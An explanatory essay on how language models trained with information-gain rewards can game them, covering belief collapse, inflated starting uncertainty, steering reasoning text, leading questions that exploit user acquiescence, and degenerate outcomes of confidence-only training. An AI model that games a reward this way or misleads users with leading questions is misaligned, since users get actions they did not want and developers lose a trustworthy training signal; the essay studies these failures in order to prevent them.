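# How language models game rewards for reducing their own uncertainty, and how to prevent it

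## What it means to reward a model for reducing its own uncertainty

An information-gain reward gives a language model a higher score during training for asking questions whose answers reduce uncertainty about what a user wants. Developers use it to teach assistants to clarify an unclear request before acting on it. However, the uncertainty has to be measured, and in several published methods the model being trained supplies the measurement. Such a model can raise its score without learning anything about the user. Researchers call it reward hacking when training produces behaviour that scores well but does not do what the designers wanted.

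Users often make ambiguous requests. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the financial table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Language models tuned to follow instructions often pick one reading and answer as if it were the only one. Prompting did not fix this when the paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model on such financial questions, about a sixth of them ambiguous. Answers were scored by word overlap with the correct ones (an F1 score, from 0 to 1). The model scored 0.312 when it answered immediately and 0.177 when it was told to always ask something first, because most of the questions were clear and the extra turn only did harm there. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions (41%) than on ambiguous ones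 (33%).

Mistakes matter more when an assistant acts on a user's behalf, because some actions are irreversible. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulated shop and airline customers and added a second language model only to ask clarifying questions. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model in that role lowered the average success rate from 15.4% to 11.9%. Larger untrained models raised it by one to three percentage points, but asked four or five questions per task. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) attribute models' weakness at asking questions to their training data. The web contains many questions but seldom records what the asker did not know, and a question that helps one asker may give another no new information.

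### Why each question earns a reward of its own

The policy is the language model in training, which decides at each turn whether to ask, what to ask and when to act. The intent is what the user actually wants, which the policy cannot see. *IntentRL* (2026) treats clarification as a decision problem in which the intent stays fixed for the whole conversation and the policy sees only the conversation so far. Real people cannot take part throughout a long training run, so developers use a user simulator, a model or program that knows the true intent and plays the user. Li and colleagues, for instance, gave the intent to OpenAI's GPT-4o and left that simulator unchanged throughout training.

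In reinforcement learning, the policy produces many conversations, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. Much of the work on clarification uses Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each request, GRPO samples a group of conversations, subtracts the group's mean reward from each conversation's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token (word or word fragment) that the policy wrote in that conversation. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, while a clipping rule and a penalty for diverging from a reference model keep each update small. For example, if one of four conversations succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful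 conversation gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

If success is the only reward, every question in the winning conversation gets +1.73, including any pointless ones. A conversation in which the policy asked the right question and then botched the booking gets −0.58 throughout. If all four conversations fail, all four advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the example request "book me a flight next week", names both the stalled groups and the uncredited good questions as reasons why training on conversations is slow. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) points out that when a conversation runs to thousands of tokens, a single reward at the end doesn't show which of many decisions earned it.

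Developers keep the success reward and add a reward for each question. Auzina and colleagues trained two small models to play Twenty Questions, in which the policy has twenty yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. After GRPO with a reward for whole games, their 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 24.4% of test games. This rose to 33.7% when they also rewarded each question that made the right word more probable. Li and colleagues instead removed the per-question reward from their method. The score on answers that followed a clarification fell from 0.768 to 0.700 for their 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.633 to nearly zero for their 3-billion-parameter model. Their figures come from single training runs, and both groups used simulated users and small models, so I would trust the direction of these gains more than their size.

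### Belief, entropy and an example

Rewarding a model for reducing uncertainty requires measuring that uncertainty. A belief is a probability distribution over possible intents, given the conversation so far, and the belief estimator is whatever computes the belief used for the reward. The estimator can be the policy itself, in which case the reward is self-measured. Auzina and colleagues use the probability that the policy assigns to the secret word after each reply, and Deng and colleagues use the policy's own network to score the user's true goal before and after each exchange. The estimator can also be external. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, counted how often each design feature occurs in 1,000 scientific diagrams and used those frequencies as the starting belief about the diagram a user has in mind.

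Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a belief, in bits. For a belief that gives probability p(i) to each intent i, it is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i),

which is zero when one intent has all the probability and largest when all intents are equally likely.

Suppose a user of a streaming service writes "cancel my subscription", and that this could mean four things:

- A: end access today and keep the account
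- B: end access today and delete the account
- C: let access run to the end of the paid month and keep the account
- D: let access run to the end of the paid month and delete the account

The belief gives each of the four intents 25%, so its entropy is 2 bits. The true intent is C. The policy asks whether access should stop today or at the end of the month. The wording favours neither answer, and each answer fits two intents. The user chooses the end of the month, which moves the belief to 50% on C and 50% on D and lowers the entropy to 1 bit. This gains 1 bit, and a neutral question about keeping the account would gain the other. Asking about a single intent would gain only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer would identify the intent one time in four, gaining 2 bits, and leave three candidates the other three times, gaining 0.42 bits.

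Measured gain is the drop in entropy that the belief estimator computes after a question and its reply. Real gain is the drop that a correct reasoner would compute from the same question and reply. In the subscription example the two agree, because the user answered truthfully and the estimator updated correctly. Sun and colleagues use the measured drop as the reward. Auzina, Deng and Li use a different but closely related formula, the likelihood gain, which rewards the increase in the log probability assigned to the true intent or correct answer.

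### The average drop in entropy equals mutual information

The appeal of the entropy drop rests on a result from the theory of experimental design, which *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) credits to Lindley (1956). The gain from a question depends on the reply, which nobody knows when the question is asked (*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, 2025), so one averages the gain over the possible replies.

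Write I for the intent and R for the reply, and let p(r | i) be the probability that a user with intent i gives reply r. The belief then predicts each reply with probability

p(r) = Σᵢ p(i) p(r | i),

and once reply r has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

p(i | r) = p(i) p(r | i) / p(r).

If replies really do occur with the probabilities p(r), the new beliefs average back to the old one: a correct reasoner cannot expect in advance to end up more confident in C in particular. This allows one to write the average drop in entropy as a single sum over all pairs of intent and reply:

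H(I) − H(I | R) = Σ p(i) p(r | i) log₂ [ p(i | r) / p(i) ].

By Bayes' rule the fraction inside the logarithm equals p(r | i) / p(r), and the same sum becomes

H(R) − H(R | I).

Here H(I | R) is the average entropy of the belief after the reply, and H(R | I) is the average uncertainty about the reply for someone who already knows the intent. The quantity is the mutual information between reply and intent. It is never negative, because knowing the intent cannot on average make the reply harder to predict. It also cannot exceed H(R), the entropy of the reply, so a yes-or-no reply provides at most 1 bit on average.

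Choudhury and colleagues show why the term H(R | I) matters with a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person is European divides the candidates almost evenly, so H(R) is 0.97 bits. The answer is nearly certain once the person is known, so H(R | I) is 0.17 and the expected gain is 0.80. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is similarly hard to predict, with H(R) at 0.89. But knowing who the person is barely helps, so H(R | I) is 0.88 and the expected gain is 0.01.

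The identity holds on average, but a single honest reply can raise the entropy. Suppose the policy assigns 70% to C and 10% to each of the three other intents, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. If it asks whether the user means C and the user says no, the three remaining intents are equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, even though the policy has learned something important.

This reward is attractive to designers because it needs no human ratings of question quality, an advantage that Sun and colleagues stress. Kong and colleagues also prove, for their own version of the reward, a minimum cumulative gain that success requires. To pick the right one of four equally likely intents every time, a policy must collect 2 bits, and to be right 90% of the time it must collect at least 1.37. The converse does not hold, so a policy can collect the reward and still get the intent wrong.

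### Assumptions that fail in practice

The derivation describes a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, which language models often do not. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared the beliefs that models stated with the correct ones as evidence came in. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated the rule. Recent reasoning models computed some of the correct beliefs exactly, and when they could run code they came close even on problems with no exact solution. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers and became overconfident too soon, and that both faults grew as the conversation lengthened. These errors appeared in models that had not been trained on the reward. Training also encourages any errors that increase the reward, and whether the measured gain can be trusted then depends on three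 further assumptions.

The belief estimator must not depend on the policy, because the derivation holds p(i) and p(r | i) fixed while comparing questions. Under a self-measured reward, each update to the policy also changes the estimator, so a rising reward may reflect better questions or a change in the estimator. Deng and colleagues deliberately use one network for both, so that the reward reflects the policy's own change of belief. They block gradients through the scoring step, which keeps the update from optimising the score directly, but the policy and the estimator still share every weight. Li and colleagues argue that such a reward drifts as the policy changes, so they score with a frozen copy of the model.

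The estimator also needs a correct model of how users answer, p(r | i). Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, note that exact measures of uncertainty would require the true distribution of answers, which is unknown, and they approximate it by training a model on records of past questions and answers. They also separate the uncertainty that further questions can remove from the noise in the replies, which no question removes. The estimator of Sun and colleagues ignores noise, so once a reply settles a feature of the diagram, the entropy of that feature drops to zero. That is reasonable for their simulated user, which answers from templates. But a real subscriber who has no view about keeping the account might answer at random, and an estimator that treated the reply as certain would report a gain of 1 bit when the true gain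 is zero. Even if only one reply in ten is wrong, the true gain from an even split is 0.53 bits.

Finally, the question itself must not count as evidence about the user's goal. Choudhury and colleagues state this as an assumption of their formula. Deng and colleagues also assume it in their derivation, where they set the probability of the goal given the conversation and the question equal to its probability given the conversation alone, reasoning that the user's intent exists before anyone asks about it. Asking doesn't change the intent, but it can change a language model's belief about the intent, which depends on all the text in the model's context, including the question. A question that opens with "Since you'll be keeping your account" may shift probability towards A and C before the user has typed a word. The reward that Deng and colleagues use compares the belief before the question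 with the belief after the reply, so it includes any such shift. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) builds on the same formulation.

These gaps allow two shortcuts. One is belief collapse, in which the belief concentrates on one intent without evidence to justify it, so the entropy falls after the exchange whatever the user replied. Under a self-measured reward, training can produce this false confidence by changing the weights that compute the belief, which breaks the assumption that the estimator does not depend on the policy.

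A leading question states or assumes an answer and invites the user to confirm it, as in "You'd like to stop today and delete your account, right?" Some users will say yes whether or not it is true, a tendency known as acquiescence. An estimator that treats their answers as true becomes nearly certain of B when the user wanted C. This breaks the assumption that the estimator models users' answers correctly. If the wording alone changes the estimator's belief, that also breaks the assumption that the question is not evidence.

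## Belief collapse: scoring well by becoming overconfident

Take the user who wrote "cancel my subscription" and wants C, access until the end of the paid month with the account kept. The policy starts with 25% on each of the four intents, which is 2 bits of entropy, and asks a question. Suppose that after any reply at all it reports 97% on A, which ends access today, and 1% on each other intent. The entropy is now

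H = −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits,

and the measured gain is 1.76 bits, against the 1 bit that the neutral question about the end date earned. The probability of the true intent has fallen from 25% to 1%. If the policy acts on this belief, the user loses access at once, with part of a paid month unused.

Entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which intents they belong to, so putting 97% on C would also have given 0.24 bits. The log probability of the true intent does distinguish the two cases, rising by 1.96 bits when the 97% is on C and falling by 4.64 bits when it is on A. If users want the four things equally often, a policy that always settles on A gains 1.96 bits of log probability for one user in four and loses 4.64 for each of the others, an average loss of 2.99 bits per conversation. The entropy reward still gives this policy 1.76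 bits every time.

A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule cannot do this, because its beliefs after the possible replies must average back to the starting 25%. Smaller exaggerations are also rewarded. If the reply leaves C and D at 50% each, a policy that reports 80% and 20% gets credit for a gain of 1.28 bits instead of 1. Training can therefore reach 97% gradually, because each small step towards overconfidence raises the score.

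Neuroscience has an older version of the problem. Under Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms act to keep their sensory input unsurprising, meaning probable under their own model of the world. Critics objected that such a creature ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what the creature expects, and that an animal that expects food, light and movement would find an empty dark room very surprising. This reply works only if the expectations stay fixed. An animal cannot easily change expectations that evolution gave it, but when a language model is rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty, every training update changes the model used to compute the reward.

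### Four routes to a false belief

In the simplest design, a prompt asks the policy to state a probability for each intent after the reply, and the reward code computes the entropy from the stated numbers. The policy generates the "97%" itself, so training can directly reinforce overconfidence by applying the advantage to that text. Suppose that three conversations in a GRPO group of four state an honest belief and gain 1 bit, while the other states 97% and gains 1.76. The mean is 1.19 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the overconfident conversation gets an advantage of +1.73 and the honest ones get −0.58. A single successful conversation among three failures got the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group. When three rewards are equal and the fourth is higher, the fourth gets +1.73 however small the difference, so an exaggeration that adds 0.01 bits produces as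 strong an update as one that adds 0.76.

Other designs estimate the belief by having the policy answer the same question several times and treating the share of samples that give an answer as its probability. If those samples also receive the advantage, training selects for agreement among them. Majority-vote methods do this by treating the most common answer in a group as correct and rewarding every response that matches it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse, as the policy learns to exploit labels that come from its own answers. If the samples are used only for measurement, their tokens receive no advantage, and training can affect them only through the weights they share with the policy.

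The policy's reasoning text can also shift the estimator's probabilities. Many models write out their reasoning before they ask or act, and an estimator that reads the whole conversation also reads this reasoning. A sentence such as "The user clearly wants to leave right away" moves probability towards A and B even though nothing in the user's message supports it. Such sentences differ between conversations in a group, so training selects for the ones that reduce entropy the most.

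A separate estimator does not help if it reads text that the policy can shape. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with the confidence of the written answer as the only reward. In one run, a fixed copy of the starting model computed that confidence. Around the hundredth update, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear when the current policy scored its own answers. This complicates the case for frozen references, which a later section discusses.

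Under a self-measured reward the estimator may also drift towards higher confidence about everything, because it shares its weights with the policy.

The last way a policy can raise its total reward is by overstating its starting uncertainty. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gains in a conversation add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, because the uncertainty at each step in between is added once and subtracted once. Suppose a policy's proper starting belief is 70% on C and 10% on each of the other three intents, which leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty to remove. If it reports 25% on each intent instead, it has 2 bits to remove, and it can earn the extra 0.64 bits without asking better questions.

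A policy can't increase its total reward by raising its uncertainty halfway through a conversation, because the rise subtracts exactly as much reward as the later fall adds. This no longer holds if a developer replaces negative gains with zero, perhaps to avoid penalizing a question whose answer raised the uncertainty. Entropies of 2, 1, 2 and 1 bits then give a total reward of 2 bits instead of 1, and the policy can repeat the cycle for as long as the conversation lasts.

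### Which routes survive when the score carries no gradient

How hard training pushes along each route depends on how the reward enters the update. Write x for the user's request, τ for a conversation, θ for the weights and π for the policy. The total gain is

u(τ, θ) = H(x, θ) − H(τ, θ),

the entropy that the weights assign before the conversation minus the entropy they assign at its end. Changing the weights changes the expected reward in two ways:

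∇E[u] = E[ u(τ, θ) ∇ log π(τ | x, θ) ] + E[ ∇u(τ, θ) ].

The left-hand term makes high-scoring conversations more probable. The right-hand term changes the weights so that the same conversation scores higher. This second effect is pure belief collapse, because the score can rise without the policy asking or learning anything different.

Blocking gradients through the scoring step, as Deng and colleagues do, removes the right-hand term. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing that term by itself. They used their confidence measure directly as the training loss, so the update could raise confidence without improving the answers. The measure rose quickly, and accuracy rose with it for a while, but then the model collapsed. When they used the same measure only to weight sampled answers through the advantage, training was stable and reached a higher accuracy.

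The conversations in a GRPO group share one request and one set of weights. If the estimator measures the starting entropy H(x, θ) before the policy has written anything, that entropy is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The subtraction also removes any rise in confidence that lowers every final entropy by the same amount. For example, rewards of 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 produce the same advantages as 1.1, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.5. So neither more confident weights nor a starting entropy that is too high can give one conversation an advantage over the others in its group. Stated beliefs and steering text do differ within the group, so training still selects for them. Drift in the weights and an inflated starting entropy need a separate argument.

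The argument for drift is that training reinforces the same tokens that serve as the belief. If the policy ends a well-scoring conversation by settling on A, the update makes "A" more probable in that context, and the estimator reads that probability in the next batch. The higher confidence is a side effect, because no conversation earned a reward for it. But training can begin to select for it through the reasoning text. Once the weights have learned to commit firmly after a phrase such as "the user clearly wants", that phrase produces a larger measured drop in uncertainty, and conversations that contain it move further ahead of the rest of their group. Developers can also select for higher confidence by keeping the checkpoint with the highest average reward. This compares different sets of weights, so the group mean no longer cancels its effect on reward.

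If the policy writes anything before the first measurement, training selects for inflated starting entropy. The policy might state its own starting probabilities or open with "This could mean several different things". Starting entropy then varies within the group, and the conversations that look most uncertain at the start have an advantage. Measuring straight after the user's request prevents this. Starting entropy can still shift as a side effect of other training, but it has little reason to rise. A model that grows more confident in general also grows more confident at the start. If it begins with 97% on A, it has only 0.24 bits left to remove, and no question can gain it more reward than that on average. The reward is highest when the model is uncertain before the user's reply and confident after it, so general overconfidence can show up as a falling reward and a policy that stops asking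 questions.

Collapse also damages the signal that should correct it. When every conversation in a group ends near zero entropy, the rewards differ by only thousandths of a bit. GRPO rescales those differences to advantages of the usual size, so the update follows noise.

### Training on confidence alone

Several groups have trained models with confidence as the only reward, and their results show how much a model can gain from confidence and how it fails. Their models answered questions in maths, science and programming and did not talk to users. Zhao and colleagues rewarded self-certainty. At each token the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and self-certainty is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between a uniform distribution and the model's distribution. Self-certainty weights all entries equally, so it depends mostly on how little probability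 the unlikely ones get, whereas entropy weights each entry by its probability and depends mostly on the likely ones.

With this reward a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, went from 54.4% to 61.2% on 500 competition maths problems. The same model reached 63.6% when the reward was for correct answers. On a set of programming problems that neither run had trained on, it reached 15.3% with self-certainty, compared with 9.3% before training and 8.5% with the correct-answer reward. Confidence clearly carried some information about quality. Other signals, which look similar on paper, did much worse:

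| Reward | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy per token | 1.5 billion | After a few updates the model wrote the same character whatever the prompt |
| Low entropy per token | 3 billion | Accuracy peaked near the level of self-certainty, then declined steadily while answers grew longer |
| Log probability of the whole answer | 3 billion | Answers shrank rapidly and accuracy dropped |
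| Log probability per token | 1.5 billion | Answers grew too long and training became unstable |
| Random 0 or 1 | 3 billion | Accuracy fell severely |

Each failure is an easy way to score well under the formula. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model that repeats itself has low entropy. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so short answers score higher. Dividing the log-probability by length removes that bias but favors long answers that contain plenty of predictable text.

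Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, got good results from the entropy reward that failed for Zhao and colleagues. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. One of the largest gains was on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school maths contest, where a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. With a control reward given only for putting the answer in the right format, the score reached 15.6%, so formatting explains only part of the improvement.

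However, the AIME set has just 30 problems, and the models trained on the same problems they were tested on, though without seeing the answers. Of the five benchmarks, only GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had separate training and test questions. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward for three of the six models and lost for the other three. Five of the differences were one percentage point or less, and the sixth was a ten-point gain. These results are weak evidence that entropy training teaches skills that carry over to new problems.

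Yang and colleagues give two conditions under which minimising entropy is informative. The starting model must already place a useful amount of probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems it is given. They interpret the reported gains as drawing out abilities the model already had. The first condition explains much of the difference between the results of Zhao and colleagues and those of Prabhudesai and colleagues. The small model whose output Zhao and colleagues reduced to a single character had no instruction tuning. Before training, it often repeated itself and solved 0.2% of GSM8K problems. Prabhudesai and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of the same size, which solved 74.5%. Random rewards fit the same pattern, ruining the untuned model in the table but raising an instruction-tuned model's average across the five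 benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.8%.

The second condition can hold at the start and fail later. According to Yang and colleagues, continued entropy minimisation may eventually produce overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning, which fits the slow decline of the 3-billion-parameter model in the table. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that their method could fail catastrophically if the model is confident in wrong answers. They argue that their models remain well calibrated overall because accuracy and confidence rose together during training. However, this correlation doesn't establish calibration. A model that is 99% confident when it is right and 97% confident when it is wrong ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is still badly overconfident. Zhao and colleagues found that training on self-certainty made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong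 ones, but also raised confidence overall. Ranking is enough for a reward that only compares answers to the same question. A reward for information gain also depends on the level of confidence, so a model that puts 97% on a wrong intent still receives 1.76 bits.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared how well the entropy of different parts of a response predicts accuracy. The entropy of the last stretch predicted it best, while the entropy of the final answer's tokens alone predicted it poorly. They conclude that confidence in those tokens is not well calibrated. A belief computed from the probability of an answer's tokens may therefore be unreliable.

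Clarification is a harder case than mathematics. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so careful reasoning can justify a model's confidence. But no amount of reasoning about "cancel my subscription" reveals whether the user wants A or C, so any belief well above 25% is unsupported until the user replies. Zhao and colleagues report a related failure. When the training data contained incomplete questions, the model could become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering questions it could not solve. The damage to benchmark scores was usually minor, and training on cleaner data repaired it, but an assistant learning to clarify has to train on incomplete requests.

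### Reading uncertainty from the policy's own answers

InfoReasoner, a method by Hu and colleagues, estimates the belief of a model that never states one. It trains models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, so a retrieved document takes the place of the user's reply. The method samples 12 short answers to the bare question to measure the belief before a search, then 12 more with the retrieved documents in the prompt to measure it afterward. A second model compares the answers in pairs, and those that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", go into one cluster. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities that the policy assigns to its members, and the entropy over clusters is the uncertainty.

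This belief is estimated from the policy's own samples, and clustering them adds further errors. An answer with a true probability of 5% is missing from more than half of all 12-sample draws, which makes the belief look narrower than it is. The sums also need to be rescaled so that they add up to one, a step missing from the printed formulas. If the 12 samples are all different and each has a probability of 0.001, the formula returns 0.12 bits, which looks like near certainty, whereas the rescaled probabilities have an entropy of 3.58 bits. Hu and colleagues found that 12 samples reproduce the estimate from 64 samples with an average error below 0.02. This shows that the estimate is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the policy's belief is justified, because the larger sample comes from the same policy.

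Hu and colleagues recognise that using the drop in this entropy as the reward can make a model confidently wrong, when its belief collapses onto an incorrect cluster. They therefore train on the change in the log probability of the cluster containing the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer. Parts of their paper, including the method overview, still describe the reward as a reduction in entropy, while the pseudocode uses the correct cluster. The two versions fail in different ways, so anyone auditing such a system should read the reward code.

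An example from Hu and colleagues shows how their reward differs from an entropy reward. The question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines, which they are. The search returned a page about a Crowded House song called "Instinct", and the policy concluded that the answer was no. The reward was −0.915, which, assuming a natural logarithm, means that the correct answer kept about 40% of its earlier probability. Hu and colleagues describe this as detecting increased uncertainty, but the reward doesn't measure uncertainty, and the policy's reasoning ended with an unqualified "no". If its sampled answers had also settled on "no", the entropy would have fallen and an entropy reward would have been positive.

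### Overconfidence without a reward for confidence

Models can become more overconfident even when training does not reward confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers to maths problems. On the 2024 AIME, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This metric groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups where confidence is too high. The model was therefore badly overconfident before training and became somewhat more so.

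They explain this with a proof that the correctness reward is highest when all probability sits on a single correct response. A policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses is also right every time, so their claim that every optimum puts all probability on one response is too strong. The proof shows that a policy can collapse onto a correct response without lowering this reward, and the experiment shows that training moved toward collapse.

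The incentive to collapse is stronger when a request is ambiguous. Suppose the evidence supports 70% on intent C and 10% on each of three other intents. A policy that samples its final action from this belief succeeds in 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of conversations. A policy that always acts on C succeeds in 70%, so a plain success reward pushes the policy towards doing that. Always choosing C is good behaviour, but if the estimator infers the belief from how often the policy chooses each action, the measured entropy falls from 1.36 bits to zero while the evidence stays the same. A success reward added to stop the policy from gaming an information-gain reward may therefore sharpen the measured belief as well.

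Ma and colleagues also show why training for accuracy and training for calibration interfere. When a model is overconfident but has higher confidence on its correct answers than on its wrong ones, the update that raises accuracy points partly against the update that reduces calibration error. On the AIME, two earlier methods that included a calibration term in the reward reduced calibration error but had lower accuracy than plain GRPO.

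Once a belief has collapsed, a reply from the user may not correct it. Suppose the policy holds 97% on A, and the user says that access should run to the end of the month. If the reply is certain to be true, it rules out A and B, and a correct update gives 50% each to C and D. The entropy rises from 0.24 bits to 1, so the policy loses 0.76 bits of reward by accepting the correction and nothing by ignoring it. If the estimator allows for one wrong reply in ten, even a correct update leaves A at 84%, so overturning the belief takes more than one contradictory reply.

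Models never trained on such a reward can also disregard replies, as GPT-4o did in the guessing games of Choudhury and colleagues. Hu and colleagues assume in their derivation that new evidence outweighs the model's earlier beliefs, but they concede that real models may show confirmation bias, in which an earlier belief still shapes the output after contrary evidence arrives.

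## Leading questions: scoring well by asking for confirmation

Belief collapse gives the policy a false belief whatever the user replies. A leading question can produce an equally false belief by drawing a misleading reply. Suppose the policy gives each of the four subscription intents 25% and, instead of asking neutrally about the end date, asks "You mean A, right?" (In a real conversation it would spell out what A is: end access today and keep the account.) Users who want A always say yes. Suppose that 60% of the users who want something else also say yes, because they are in a hurry, misread the option or don't like to contradict. The probability of a yes is then

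0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70,

and after a yes Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.25 / 0.70 = 36%, with 21% on each of the other intents. That belief has an entropy of 1.96 bits, so the yes has removed only 0.04 bits. A no is more informative. Users who want A never say no, so it rules out A and removes 0.415 bits. The average real gain is

0.70 × 0.041 + 0.30 × 0.415 = 0.15 bits.

An estimator that treats every yes as true becomes certain of A and reports a gain of 2 bits. After a no it correctly reports 0.415, so the average measured gain is

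0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 0.415 = 1.52 bits.

The neutral question about the end date has a gain of 1 bit by either measure, so the leading question earns a higher reward while providing about 15% as much information. Out of 100 users, 70 say yes to the leading question, but only 25 of them want A. If the policy acts on the yes, the other 45 get something they did not want, and 30 of those lose access they have already paid for.

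The 60% rate of false agreement (the share of users who say yes when the suggestion is wrong) is an assumption. The table shows the average gain from the same question, in bits, at other rates.

| False agreement | Real gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

A leading question scores better as false agreement becomes more common, even though the answers reveal less. Its average measured gain passes the neutral question's 1 bit when the rate of false agreement reaches about 16%.

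GRPO can require a higher rate of false agreement before it favours the leading question. If one conversation in a group of four asks the leading question and the other three ask the neutral one, the neutral conversations each get a reward of 1, and the leading one gets 2 after a yes or 0.415 after a no. The leading question's advantage is then +1.73 after a yes and −1.73 after a no, however far its reward is from 1. Training therefore favours it only if a yes is more likely than a no, which requires a false agreement rate above one third. At a rate of 60%, its average advantage is +0.69.

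The leading question also has less of an advantage when the reward covers a whole conversation, because the total gain cannot exceed the starting 2 bits. Two neutral questions always earn all 2 bits, while a policy that suggests A and, after a no, suggests B earns 1.92 on average. But that policy asks only 1.3 questions on average, so it scores higher if the developer subtracts more than about 0.11 bits per question to keep conversations short. It also scores higher if training compares questions one turn at a time, as Deng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues do. The leading question gains most when the policy is most uncertain. With eight equally likely intents and 60% false agreement, its measured gain averages 2.02 bits and its real gain 0.08, while a neutral yes-or-no question still earns 1 bit.

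### A yes-or-no form, a push towards yes and a named answer

"You mean A, right?" has three features that are easy to confuse, and only two of them make the measured gain wrong.

The leading question is a yes-or-no question about a single intent. If the user answers honestly, the estimator correctly values it at 0.81 bits, 0.19 bits less than the neutral question. The reward therefore already accounts for the drawback of asking about only one intent, and no further remedy is needed for it.

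The wording also pushes the user towards yes. A truthful user gives the same answer to "Do you want A?" and "You mean A, right?", but more of the other users falsely agree with the second. In Bayes' rule, the wording changes p(r | i), the probability of each reply given the intent. The estimator is wrong because it uses one model of the user's answers for every wording. If it used the rate of false agreement for each wording, it would value the leading version at 0.15 bits, and the incentive to ask it would disappear.

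Finally, the question itself can shift the estimator's belief by suggesting an answer before the user replies. Suppose the estimator is a language model, and reading "You mean A, right?" raises its belief in A from 25% to 70%, leaving 10% on each of the other three intents. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.36, so the policy gets a reward of 0.64 bits for its own words, even if the user replies "Sorry, what?" and the belief stays at 70%.

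The reward used by Deng and colleagues shows where this credit enters. Write g for the user's true goal, x for the conversation so far, q for the question and r for the reply. The reward then splits into two parts:

log P(g | x, q, r) − log P(g | x) = [ log P(g | x, q) − log P(g | x) ] + [ log P(g | x, q, r) − log P(g | x, q) ].

The left-hand bracket is the credit for the question's text, which their derivation assumes to be zero, and the right-hand bracket is the credit for the reply. The score is the average log probability of the words in a written description of the true goal, so naming a wrong answer should usually lower the policy's reward. But language models tend to assign words a higher probability after reading them, so a question that recites all four options could raise the score whichever option is true. The paper does not report how large this effect is. Li and colleagues remove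 one turn from the conversation and rescore it. The next section considers which parts of an exchange a reward should credit.

### How people answer leading questions

Survey researchers have studied false agreement for decades. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites studies that found it in political surveys and personality questionnaires. It also cites a 1999 review by the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who estimated the effect at around 10%. One explanation is that respondents avoid contradicting someone they take to be an authority. Guides to survey design therefore advise against yes-or-no and agree-or-disagree items, and prefer "Is the weather good or bad?" to "Is the weather good?"

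If that means one false yes in ten, the leading question in the subscription example has a measured gain of 0.93 bits, slightly less than the neutral question. Ordinary acquiescence would then inflate a confirmation question's score, but not enough to make it the best choice. Ordinary acquiescence would also not explain the 60% in the example, which would take something else, such as wording that makes it awkward to say no or options the user has not thought about.

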